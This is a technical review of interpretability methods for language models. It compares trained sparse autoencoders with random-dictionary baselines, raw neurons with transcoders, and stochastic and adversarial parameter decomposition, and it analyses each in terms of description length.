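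The soft-frozen decoder is the baseline that rivals the trained SAE on causal editing, but it isn't very random. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within any latent's permitted range, but a latent can be useful without matching a feature so closely. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even under the strictest limit tested, a cosine of 0.95 with the starting point, a latent can reach 0.31 with a perpendicular feature.

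We can also express this freedom in bits. If the receiver already has the random starting points, the 0.8 limit on each direction saves only about 0.74 bits per number. At 8 bits per number, over 90% of the dictionary's length remains, so training can still store a lot of information in it.

Labelling scores have a related problem, because labels describe when a latent is active, and that depends on the encoder, which training was free to adjust in the soft-frozen SAE. The test used 50 texts that activate a latent and 50 that don't, so guessing would score 0.50. The soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, which is surprisingly high for random projections but well below the trained SAE.

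These experiments show that a good score isn't enough without a baseline, which is also how Korznikov and colleagues describe their conclusion. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will predict almost any concept by chance, and probing tests select those few. The experiments don't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones.

Later papers have used similar controls. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) first detected the effect of fine-tuning through a trained SAE, then replaced the SAE's encoder with random directions. The effect was 15.9 standard deviations from ordinary variation between runs with the trained encoder and 16.4 with random directions. The paper therefore stopped treating the effect as evidence about SAE features, although it tried only one random dictionary. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders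 with Concept Annotations* (2026) used images with known concepts to test several scores on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. Only the paper's own matching scores and one other, TAPAScore, clearly distinguished the trained SAEs from both controls.

### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. They built the activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct width and L0.

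When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK allows the same number of active latents on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs failed because of their training or design. However, TopK didn't show the same advantage on Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one.

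In a second test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. These percentages count rare and common features equally. The SAEs mostly found the most common features, and in this dataset the most common 7% to 9% account for roughly 50% to 60% of all occurrences, while the most common 43% account for almost 99%. A dictionary can therefore capture most of the feature occurrences on a typical input and still miss most of the features, much as the capacity-allocation model predicts.

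### Decompositions that a complexity measure should reject

These controls suggest a minimum standard for complexity measures. A measure is wrong or incomplete if it ranks a decomposition that explains nothing or almost nothing above a real explanation.

| Trivial decomposition | Why it can look good | What to count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for every possible sequence | L0 of 1 | The dictionary |
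| No latents, with the error term added back | Exact match, L0 of 0 | The error |
| One latent for every token in the vocabulary | L0 of 1, perfect labels | The error in later layers |
| A separate weight component for every input | One active component | The stored components |
| The whole network as one component | One active component | The component's own complexity |
| Random directions with a trained encoder | Good labels and probing scores | The error |

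Raw neurons are not on the list, because they come with the network and are a serious baseline.

The random dictionary is the hardest case because the receiver can regenerate it from a short program and a random seed, which take almost no bits to describe. The frozen decoder in the table above also uses the covariance of real activations, which adds about 21 million bits at 8 bits per number. The trained decoder takes 1.36 billion bits. If a measure counts the dictionary and the active latents but leaves out the error, the random dictionary gets a much better score.

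Korznikov and colleagues didn't calculate description lengths, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Specifying which 160 of the 73,728 latents are active takes about 1,640 bits, and encoding their values at 7 bits each takes another 1,120. The total is about 2,760 bits per token for every dictionary. The last column gives the length of an ideal dense code with the same error, assuming Gaussian activations with equal variance in every direction.

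| Dictionary | Variance unexplained | Sparse code, bits per token | Dense code, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 14.8% | 2,760 | 3,180 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 21.5% | 2,760 | 2,550 |
| Frozen decoder | 43.0% | 2,760 | 1,400 |
| Frozen encoder | 52.5% | 2,760 | 1,070 |

Only the trained dictionary gives a shorter code than the dense one. The frozen decoder needs about twice as many bits as the corresponding dense code, so it would probably be rejected on description length. As with GPT-2, unequal variance would shorten the dense code. That strengthens the case against the random dictionaries, but it might also make the trained dictionary's code longer than the dense code.

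Given enough text, the trained dictionary should also give a shorter total description than the frozen one. If both have to reach the trained SAE's error, the frozen decoder needs up to 1,770 extra bits of corrections per token. At that rate, the savings offset the trained dictionary's longer description after about 750,000 tokens. With unequal variances, it would take more tokens.

A proper test would train ordinary and frozen SAEs at several widths and sparsity levels, with several seeds for each. It would use every dictionary to compress new activations to the same error. The description length would include the latents, the corrections and the decoder, but a random decoder would count only as its seed. A dense code fitted to the same activations would be the reference. If the trained dictionaries did not give clearly shorter descriptions than both the frozen dictionaries and the dense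 code, either the coding scheme or the SAEs would be failing to capture learned structure.

The same test would probably give a different result on an untrained network. Heap and colleagues found that dictionaries reconstruct the activations of trained and randomised models about equally well at the same sparsity, so a test that counts only the description length of the activations might pass both. Counting the network's own description would separate them, because the receiver can rebuild a randomised Pythia model from a seed and two numbers per weight matrix, which is far shorter than any learned dictionary.

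## Raw neurons as the baseline to beat

A random dictionary can be described by its seed alone, and neurons need no extra description because they come with the network. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error if all of them are kept. A learned dictionary has to justify its extra description length by using fewer units, or units that people understand more easily. Until 2026, most interpretability researchers assumed that learned dictionaries did both.

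### The evidence against neurons

The assumption rested mainly on polysemanticity, since a reader who sees that a neuron is active can't tell which of its several meanings applies.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested neurons directly in 2025. They set every neuron below a threshold to zero, counted the rest as active, and repeated this at a range of thresholds. They compared these pruned networks with transcoders on reconstruction error, number of active units and automated interpretability scores. Both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders did substantially better than neurons on every measure. The researchers noted that the rest of their circuit-tracing method also works with neurons and can still give useful insights, but argued that transcoders are worth training because their circuits are clearer and more compact.

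This test puts neurons at a disadvantage. An MLP layer's output is a sum over thousands of neurons, and many small contributions can add up to a lot even if none matters individually. Nothing in the pruned network compensates for removing them, whereas training adjusts a transcoder's latents to work as well as possible in limited numbers.

### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead asked how many neurons a particular behaviour depends on. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should score "have" higher than "has". The measure $m$ is the difference between these two scores.

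For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units by their effect on $m$, and 40 more pairs to test the result. The highest-ranked units form the circuit $C$. To test it, they fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average value and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the units averaged. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full preference for the right verb. They also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving everything else intact, which should bring the same ratio down to 0.

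Two changes of method made the neuron circuits small. The more important one changed what counted as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the 4,096 outputs of an MLP layer. The layer applies its nonlinear function one step earlier, to each of 14,336 numbers separately, which gives those numbers individual roles that the outputs don't have. Treating these numbers as the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

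The second change was a better way to rank the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves each activation gradually from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other and averages the gradient of $m$ along the way. This took ten backward passes through the network and gave noisy results. The replacement, called RelP, takes one. It freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation and part of the MLP's nonlinear function at their values on the current sentence, and scores a unit $v$ by

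$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two sentences. One correction is necessary. In a gated MLP, each neuron multiplies two functions of the same input, so after freezing it has the form $h = s\,(\mathbf{w}_g\cdot\mathbf{x})(\mathbf{w}_u\cdot\mathbf{x})$. Multiplying its gradient by the input gives $2h$, which counts the neuron's effect twice, so RelP halves the gradient.

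With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores in both tests, and the circuits were about as small as those built from SAE latents. Arora and colleagues got similar results for two Gemma 2 models, using SAEs of two widths for one of them.

Equal circuit sizes favour the neurons. The SAE circuits could include error terms, each of which contains 4,096 numbers. It takes about 19 bits to specify one of the model's 458,752 neurons and 20 to specify one of the roughly one million latents in a full set of these SAEs. That set also has about 8.6 billion weights, more than the language model.

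The result is narrower than the title suggests. Fixing units at their averages preserves whatever the sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons explain the choice between singular and plural, but not the prediction that a verb comes next. The count also doesn't measure how many neurons are active, since nearly all of them could be active while only a few affect this choice. The connections are far from sparse, since keeping over 80% of the effect took about 100,000 of them.

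Another experiment used questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The researchers found 257 influential neurons for this question and picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels. They fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which match the groups Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Strengthening or reversing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. Choosing 23 of the 257 neurons by hand makes it easy to select ones that fit a neat explanation, but Anthropic's researchers also grouped their latents by hand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

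### Pruned neurons as a narrow transcoder

Those experiments compared neurons only with SAEs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) compared neurons with transcoders, and gave the neurons some of the advantages that transcoders have.

They first split each neuron in two. A gated neuron's activation is $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, where $g = \mathbf{w}_g\cdot\mathbf{x}$, $u = \mathbf{w}_u\cdot\mathbf{x}$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that hardly changes large positive numbers. The activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs can mean different things. When $g$ is large, $a \approx gu$, and its gradient is

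$$\nabla a \approx u\,\mathbf{w}_g + g\,\mathbf{w}_u .$$

If $g$ and $u$ are similar in size, this points along $\mathbf{w}_u + \mathbf{w}_g$ for positive activations and along $\mathbf{w}_u - \mathbf{w}_g$ for negative ones. Each half of the neuron therefore has one read direction and one write direction, like a transcoder latent. Keeping only the $k$ strongest halves on each token, with $k$ between 32 and 128, turns the MLP layer into a narrow transcoder, which has 20,480 latents per layer for Gemma 3 4B.

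On its own this works very badly. In Gemma 3 4B the error is larger than the variance of the output it is supposed to reconstruct. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore added a learned linear correction to each layer,

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W\mathbf{y} + \mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ is the pruned layer's output. They trained the corrections on about 160 million tokens to reduce both the reconstruction error and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

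With the correction, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders in every model compared, but their reconstruction error remained substantially higher. Adding a direct linear path from the layer's input, and then extra vectors for each neuron, reduced the reconstruction error without improving the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

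That is plausible, since squared error weights every direction equally. But the corrections were trained partly to reduce KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons do better, and the paper reports no similar fine-tuning of the transcoders. A fair test would give each transcoder the same kind of correction and the same training. Without that test, the result shows that a simple correction makes pruned neurons competitive, but not that neurons are inherently better at preserving behaviour.

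### Latents that copy neurons

The same paper offers a simpler reason why neurons compete so well. Many transcoder latents are approximate copies of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder both have high cosine similarity with the directions of the same neuron. They usually require a similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7, which is practically impossible to reach by chance in thousands of dimensions.

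They looked for these neuron-aligned latents in 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. With a limit of 0.7, such latents made up 4% to 31% of the dictionary in the second half of each network. Because these latents were active much more often than others, they accounted for 14% to 59% of all activations, and for more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. The share is larger at some individual layers, reaching 83% two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B with a limit of 0.6.

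Neuron-aligned latents are more selective than the neurons they copy. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron-aligned latent is active about a third as often as its neuron, mostly when the neuron is strongly active. This may help a reader, but a threshold on the neuron would provide much of the same benefit without the latent.

A transcoder can be expected to copy some neurons, because it learns to imitate a layer made of them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this with a model whose MLP output is by design a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. The average cosine similarity between these vectors and their closest counterparts was 53% higher for a transcoder than for an SAE. But a network can imitate a layer without recovering all of its neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second MLP, with exactly the same design and width as a Gemma layer, to reproduce that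 layer's output. The second MLP left 2.3% of the variance unexplained but matched only 73% of the neurons.

They also compared the *Jacobians* of the layer and its transcoder, the matrices that describe how each one's output responds to small changes in the input. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians have a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron-aligned latents alone also reach about 0.3, while the other latents alone reach only about 0.05. The layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a latent that copies an active neuron must match part of it. But a latent that combined several active neurons should also match part of it, so the other latents' low similarity still counts against them.

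Shabalin and Piotrowski's case study of arithmetic is less clear than their paper suggests. Earlier research had traced two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same part of the activation space, 63 of which closely match neurons. Removing the contributions of all 87 reduced the model's accuracy from 94% to 31%. Removing only the 63 close matches reduced it to 75%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They treat those 24 as artefacts of training. But once the close matches are removed, also removing the 24 lowers accuracy from 75% to 31%, so the 24 seem to carry information that the model needs when the close matches are gone.

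### What survives a wider dictionary and a new seed

If a transcoder captures something that neurons don't, a wider one should capture more of it, and a second training run should recover it. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with up to about a million latents, 64 of them active per token. They counted a latent as stable if it matched one in the other run under the same 0.7 criterion used in the SAE seed comparisons.

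| Width | Stable latents | Stable and neuron-aligned | Stable but not neuron-aligned | Stable latents' share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 | 25% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 | 22% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 | 14% |

The widest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only 2.2 times as many stable ones. About 86% of its activations come from latents that a second run wouldn't reproduce. It has roughly as many stable latents as the layer has half-neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski see little reason to expect that widening the dictionary will fix the problem by itself.

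However, the stable latents that aren't copies of neurons increase more than fivefold across the table, and at the largest width they are the majority. They are just expensive. Going from 256,000 latents to a million adds about 4 billion weights and 3,700 stable latents of this kind, which is over a million weights for each. One latent has only 5,120 weights, so nearly all of the addition goes to latents that don't recur. (All of these transcoders had the same training budget, so the widest may simply need more training.)

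The training method matters even more. The transcoders in the table use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained some with JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. At a width of 262,000, the JumpReLU transcoders had 67,000 stable latents, of which at most 13,000 were neuron-aligned, so at least 54,000 aren't copies of any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these latents, but they are the best evidence in the paper that transcoders find consistent structure beyond single neurons.

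Differences in how far latents move during training may explain part of this. In the TopK transcoders, the encoders of latents that don't match neurons kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting points, similar to the partly frozen random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues. Two latents that stay close to different random directions can't end up the same. In the JumpReLU transcoder whose starting point was saved, most latents in use had moved far from it.

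### Where transcoders do better

Large dictionaries don't have the advantage one would expect in ordinary probing tests. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared classifiers that used one neuron with classifiers that used one latent, on 113 tasks covering topics such as sentiment, facts and programming languages. Each classifier's score was the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Neurons scored higher on average in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.07.

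Transcoders did consistently better at detecting two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore collected 1,500 phrases such as "social security" and "public health" and tested the first six layers of several models. In Gemma 3 4B, classifiers using eight neurons scored about as well as those using eight latents. But they also chose the best single unit for each phrase and looked at the text that activated it most strongly. That text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder's latents and for none of the neurons. The neurons carry the information only in combination, so inspecting them one by one won't reveal it.

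This advantage varies widely between transcoders. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 22% for a transcoder trained to work at several widths at once and under 3% for an ordinary TopK transcoder. Single neurons can also do better in other model designs. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that divides a much larger set of neurons among 128 specialised groups, 20% of the chosen neurons passed the same test.

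Transcoders generally compare better with raw neurons in early layers. In one Gemma 3 4B transcoder, neuron-aligned latents account for 22% of activations in the first half of the network and 53% in the second. Most of the transcoders show the same pattern. Early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would give a dictionary more mixed features to separate.

Weaker activations are also harder to interpret for neurons than for latents. In one test, a language model was given ten texts for each of two units and had to decide which unit a new text belonged to. It did about equally well for neurons and latents when the texts came from their strongest activations. When the texts covered the full range of activations, its accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons. Keeping only the top few dozen neurons on each token partly avoids this problem, but it also discards the activations that are hardest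 to explain.

Transcoders can also give more complete circuits than neurons. The *replacement score* measures how much of the prompt's influence on the output passes through the chosen units rather than through error terms. With 10 to 100 units per token, Google's Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored higher than neurons, though the paper's TopK transcoders did not. Without pruning, neurons would score perfectly, but the graph would be enormous.

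### What the extra weights buy

For Gemma 3 4B, the linear correction is a 2,560-by-2,560 matrix and a vector. That is about 6.6 million parameters per layer, 8% as many as the MLP layer has. The wide transcoder for the same layer has 205 times as many parameters as the correction. If the replacement model doesn't have to include the original layer, the correction adds almost no parameters, because multiplying it into the layer's last matrix doesn't change that matrix's size. The resulting layer has slightly altered neurons, which is a small departure from using the network's own parts.

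The transcoder's lower reconstruction error can still be worth the extra weights if the aim is to transmit the layer's outputs. The paper doesn't give exact errors for the corrected neurons, so suppose the transcoder leaves half as much variance unexplained as they do. By the residual formula, that saves up to half a bit for each of 2,560 numbers, or 1,280 bits per token. With 64 units active, naming latents takes about 235 bits more than naming half-neurons, because there are more latents. The net saving is about 1,045 bits per token, which offsets the transcoder's additional 10.7 billion bits (at 8 bits per weight) after about 10 million tokens.

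In the published comparisons, however, those bits do not help preserve the model's predictions, since the corrected neurons already have the lower KL divergence. The case for the transcoder then depends on whether its latents are easier to understand. That case is reasonable for phrases in early layers but much weaker in late layers, where the active latents are often copies of neurons that the network already provides without extra bits.

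A dictionary could also be much shorter if it described its latents in terms of neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red". One of the TopK transcoders from the paper has a latent that responds specifically to "red", and a weighted sum of four neurons has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with its decoder vector. Listing the four neurons and their weights takes about 90 bits, while the decoder vector takes about 20,000 at 8 bits per number. The four-neuron approximation misses 28% of the vector's squared length, and nobody has shown that most latents can be approximated this well. However, when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder to keep its latents close to such combinations, its unexplained variance rose only from 19.5%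 to 21.3%.

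## Measuring description length in the weights

A network's neurons already divide its MLP weights into simple parts. Each neuron corresponds to one row of an MLP layer's first matrix, which weights the neuron's inputs, and one column of the second, which weights its contribution to the layer's output. If we fill the rest of the matrix with zeros, each row or column becomes a *rank-one* matrix, which two vectors specify completely. The matrices for all the neurons add up to exactly the layer's weights.

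We can write the same weights as a sum of rank-one matrices in many ways. In parameter decomposition, we look for a sum in which few terms matter on any given input. Because the weights are a fixed set of numbers, we can compare the total size of a decomposition with that of the network.

### Attribution-based and stochastic decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition* in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). They argue that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is accurate but needlessly long. Their method writes the network's full list of parameters as a sum of components, each of which can span several layers.

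The paper's appendix derives the preference for few, simple components from description length. Suppose there are $C$ components, and a sender wants to tell a receiver which ones the network uses on an input $x$ and how much they matter. Naming a component takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and each rank-one matrix inside it takes another $\alpha$ bits:

$$L(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{used on}\ x} \left(\log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c\right),$$

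where $r_c$ is the component's total rank, the number of rank-one matrices needed to build it. With 1,024 components and $\alpha = 8$, two rank-one components that the network always uses together take 36 bits. Merging them into one component of rank two saves a name and reduces this to 26. If the network usually needs only one of the two, merging wastes bits, because the sender then pays for both whenever either is in use.

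The value of $\alpha$ therefore controls how finely the method divides the network. When $\alpha$ is zero, the shortest description is the whole network as one component. As $\alpha$ grows, only matrices that are nearly always used together stay merged, and in the limit every component has rank one.

In practice, the method estimated each component's importance from gradients and kept the $k$ most important. It found the known mechanisms in several toy networks, but it was impractical for anything larger because each component had as many parameters as the whole network. For a 67-million-parameter model, 10,000 components would take 670 billion parameters. The results also depended heavily on choosing the right $k$, and gradients can poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

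*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed these problems. Its method splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory. It also replaces the gradient estimates with small trained networks that predict how far each subcomponent can be reduced without changing the output, and tests those predictions by reducing subcomponents at random. The method recovered the mechanisms of some toy networks where the earlier method had failed, but Bushnaq and colleagues didn't apply it to a language model.

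### Subcomponents, masks and an adversary

*Adversarial parameter decomposition*, or VPD, is the version that Braun and colleagues used on their 67-million-parameter language model. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Subcomponent $c$ takes the dot product of the incoming activation with $\mathbf{v}_c$ and outputs $\mathbf{u}_c$ scaled by the result. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Training keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small.

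A separate neural network, the *causal-importance network*, assigns every subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token position. Zero means that removing the subcomponent, completely or partly, should leave the model's predictions unchanged. One means that the model needs all of it. To test these predictions, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a *mask*

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1 .$$

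The mask is 1 when $g_c$ is 1, whatever $r_c$ is, and can take any value from 0 to 1 when $g_c$ is 0. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so it should never be needed. Training penalises high importances and any change the masks cause in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence.

The choice of $r_c$ determines how strict the test is. Sampling $r_c$ at random mostly tests typical combinations and can miss a few that do great damage. VPD therefore also trains against an adversary, which repeatedly adjusts the values of $r_c$ in whatever direction changes the predictions most. Braun and colleagues found that after training without the adversary, such a search could make the masked model's predictions worse than random.

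An unrestricted adversary would be too strict, for much the same reason that worst-case bounds were too strict for the compact proofs. When many circuits share the same neurons, the unused ones each add a little noise, which normally cancels out. An adversary could keep the circuits whose noise is positive and remove those whose noise is negative, which would change the output even though the model doesn't use any of them. To make it harder to exploit accidents of a single text, the training adversary carries its choices over from one batch of text to the next, and the evaluation adversary must use the same values for all the texts in a batch.

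### Why one component per input fails the test

Removing all the unimportant parts at once and checking that the output is preserved is a weaker test than removing them in every combination. Braun and colleagues show with a counterexample that this weaker test would accept a worthless decomposition.

Suppose that for every input, we invent a component that gives the right output on that input, and mark it as important only there. We then add a last component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of all the others, and mark it as never important. The components add up exactly to the original weights, only one is active at a time, and the active one gives the right output. But they amount to a lookup table of the training data, and someone could construct them without looking inside the network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* has an earlier version of the argument, in which the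 invented components are expert networks for different tasks.

A network with a single weight shows how the stricter test catches this. Suppose the network multiplies its input by 3, and we invent a component with weight 3 for each of 100 inputs. The components must sum to the network's weight, so we need one last component with weight 3 − 300 = −297.

| Components kept on input 1 | Resulting weight |
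|---|---|
| All 101 | 3 |
| Only the component for input 1 | 3 |
| Those for inputs 1 and 2 | 6 |
| All except the last | 300 |

The lookup table passes if we keep everything or remove everything unimportant, but it fails for almost every mask in between. With a random mask, the weight would typically be off by about 86, and an adversarially chosen mask could put it off by 297.

The same test should prevent the weight equivalent of feature splitting. Suppose the network has one mechanism that needs two subcomponents, and a decomposition replaces them with dozens of specialised ones and marks only one as important at a time. Masks that leave several of the others on would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction. The test also detects two parts that cancel each other out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

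### Why frequently used parts need more bits

Restricting subcomponents to rank one doesn't guarantee that each has a single job. If two unrelated circuits read the same direction $\mathbf{v}$ and write to $\mathbf{u}_1$ and $\mathbf{u}_2$, their sum is

$$\mathbf{u}_1\mathbf{v}^\top + \mathbf{u}_2\mathbf{v}^\top = (\mathbf{u}_1+\mathbf{u}_2)\mathbf{v}^\top,$$

which still has rank one. Counting active subcomponents gives no reason to separate the circuits, since one of the two would be active whenever the combined version is. VPD therefore has a second penalty, which grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often a subcomponent is important.

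Braun and colleagues motivate this penalty by asking how precisely a sender has to specify each subcomponent. Storing its numbers with $b$ bits each introduces a rounding error of about $a_1 2^{-b}$. Suppose that an error of size $\delta$ does damage $a_2\delta^n$ on each token where the subcomponent matters, and none elsewhere. If it matters on $s$ tokens and the total damage has to stay below $\varepsilon$, then

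$$s\,a_2\left(a_1 2^{-b}\right)^n < \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b > \frac{1}{n}\log_2 s + \text{constant}.$$

KL divergence usually grows with the square of a small error, so $n = 2$. Doubling a subcomponent's use then adds half a bit to the description of each of its numbers, the same rate as in the code that Fel and colleagues use for dictionaries.

If $f_c$ is the fraction of tokens on which subcomponent $c$ matters, the number of bits needed to describe the subcomponents in use on an average token includes a term that grows as $\sum_c f_c \log_2 f_c$. VPD's penalty is close to $\sum_c f_c \log_2(1+s_c)$, where $s_c$ is the number of token positions in the batch on which the subcomponent matters. In a training batch of 32,768 positions, a subcomponent that matters on half of them has a penalty of 7.0. Splitting it into two subcomponents that each matter on a quarter of the positions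 lowers the total penalty to 6.5.

The derivation assumes that rounding a subcomponent is harmless wherever the subcomponent is unimportant. The masks don't fully test this, because they only shrink a subcomponent, while rounding also slightly changes the direction of its vectors. Braun and colleagues say they chose the penalty largely because it worked.

The penalty also measures the length of the parts in use on one token, not the storage needed for the whole decomposition. Splitting an MLP subcomponent in two doubles its 3,840 numbers to 7,680. If we ignore the constant, each number takes 6.5 bits instead of 7, so storage rises from about 27,000 bits to 50,000. A code that sent the whole decomposition once would usually be shorter if the two circuits were kept together.

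### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism may need several subcomponents, possibly in different layers, so Braun and colleagues add a step that groups them by description length. A group counts as in use whenever any member is. With $k$ groups, where group $i$ is in use $s_i$ times and has rank $r_i$, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^k s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right),$$

which is the formula from the first paper summed over a dataset. Each part of it is for a different kind of receiver. Someone who already has the full list of groups needs only the names, at $\log_2 k$ bits each. Someone who wants to understand a single input and has no list needs the actual matrices, whose size is proportional to their rank.

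The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs, choosing at random but with a strong preference for the merges that save the most. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped saving bits. For two equally common rank-one groups, merging is worthwhile if

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

where $q$ is the chance that one is in use given that the other is. With 10,000 groups and $\alpha = 10$, they have to be in use together at least 60% of the time.

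If we took the second receiver literally, $\alpha$ would have to be the full length of a rank-one matrix, which is about 31,000 bits for an MLP subcomponent at 8 bits per number. Two subcomponents would then merge only if they were in use together more than 99.97% of the time. In practice, $\alpha$ reflects how much a reader minds looking at another matrix rather than a measured length. Braun and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully and rarely used the groups, because most subcomponents made sense individually. Their algorithm compares subcomponents only at the same token position, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts work at different positions.

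### A decomposed language model

Braun and colleagues decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of the four-layer language model. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still alive at the end of training, meaning that each had an average importance above one in a million. An average token uses 205 of them. Specifying which 205 takes about 1,440 bits if we treat all the live subcomponents as equally common. Unlike the SAE codes, this message doesn't have to include values, because anyone with the weights and the text can calculate them.

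Some of the subcomponents give very short descriptions of behaviour. Many attention heads in the second layer pay extra attention to the previous few tokens, and most of this effect comes from one subcomponent in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, each consisting of 1,536 numbers. (An attention head compares queries from one token with keys from earlier ones to determine how much weight each earlier token gets.) Removing the pair's contribution eliminated the effect in every head where it had been strong or moderate.

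The decomposition as a whole is less accurate. The table gives the model's loss on new text and the share of pretraining compute recovered, which here comes from the model's own training curve. None of the decomposed versions includes the remainder.

| What remains of the weights | Loss, nats per token | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
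| Unimportant subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The second row includes all 38,912 subcomponents, so it shows that they add up to nearly the right weights but doesn't simplify anything. The claim that a token needs only about 205 of them depends on the later rows, where the method recovers between 8% and 27% of the compute. Braun and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary recovered 10% while replacing only one layer. This comparison favors their method, but it is loose because the two language models are very different and may have used their training compute with different efficiency.

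The decomposition also fails its own strictest test. When an adversary searches for harmful masks, the damage depends on how long it searches:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original, nats |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents makes the model much worse than this uniform model. Braun and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive an unlimited search, because of the noise from unused circuits, but they expect that a better decomposition could survive a much longer one. They don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest requiring it only for changes researchers would realistically make.

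### A stable count but unstable parts

Changing the number of subcomponents given to VPD hardly affected how many it used. Braun and colleagues ran it with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents as in the main run, and each time 6,500 to 7,000 were alive. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. By contrast, widening transcoders from 4,000 to 32,000 latents increased the number alive almost proportionally.

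(This test counts a subcomponent as alive if it is active at least once per million tokens. The main run is one of the four points, so the same decomposition has 9,972 live subcomponents by one definition and at most 7,000 by the other.)

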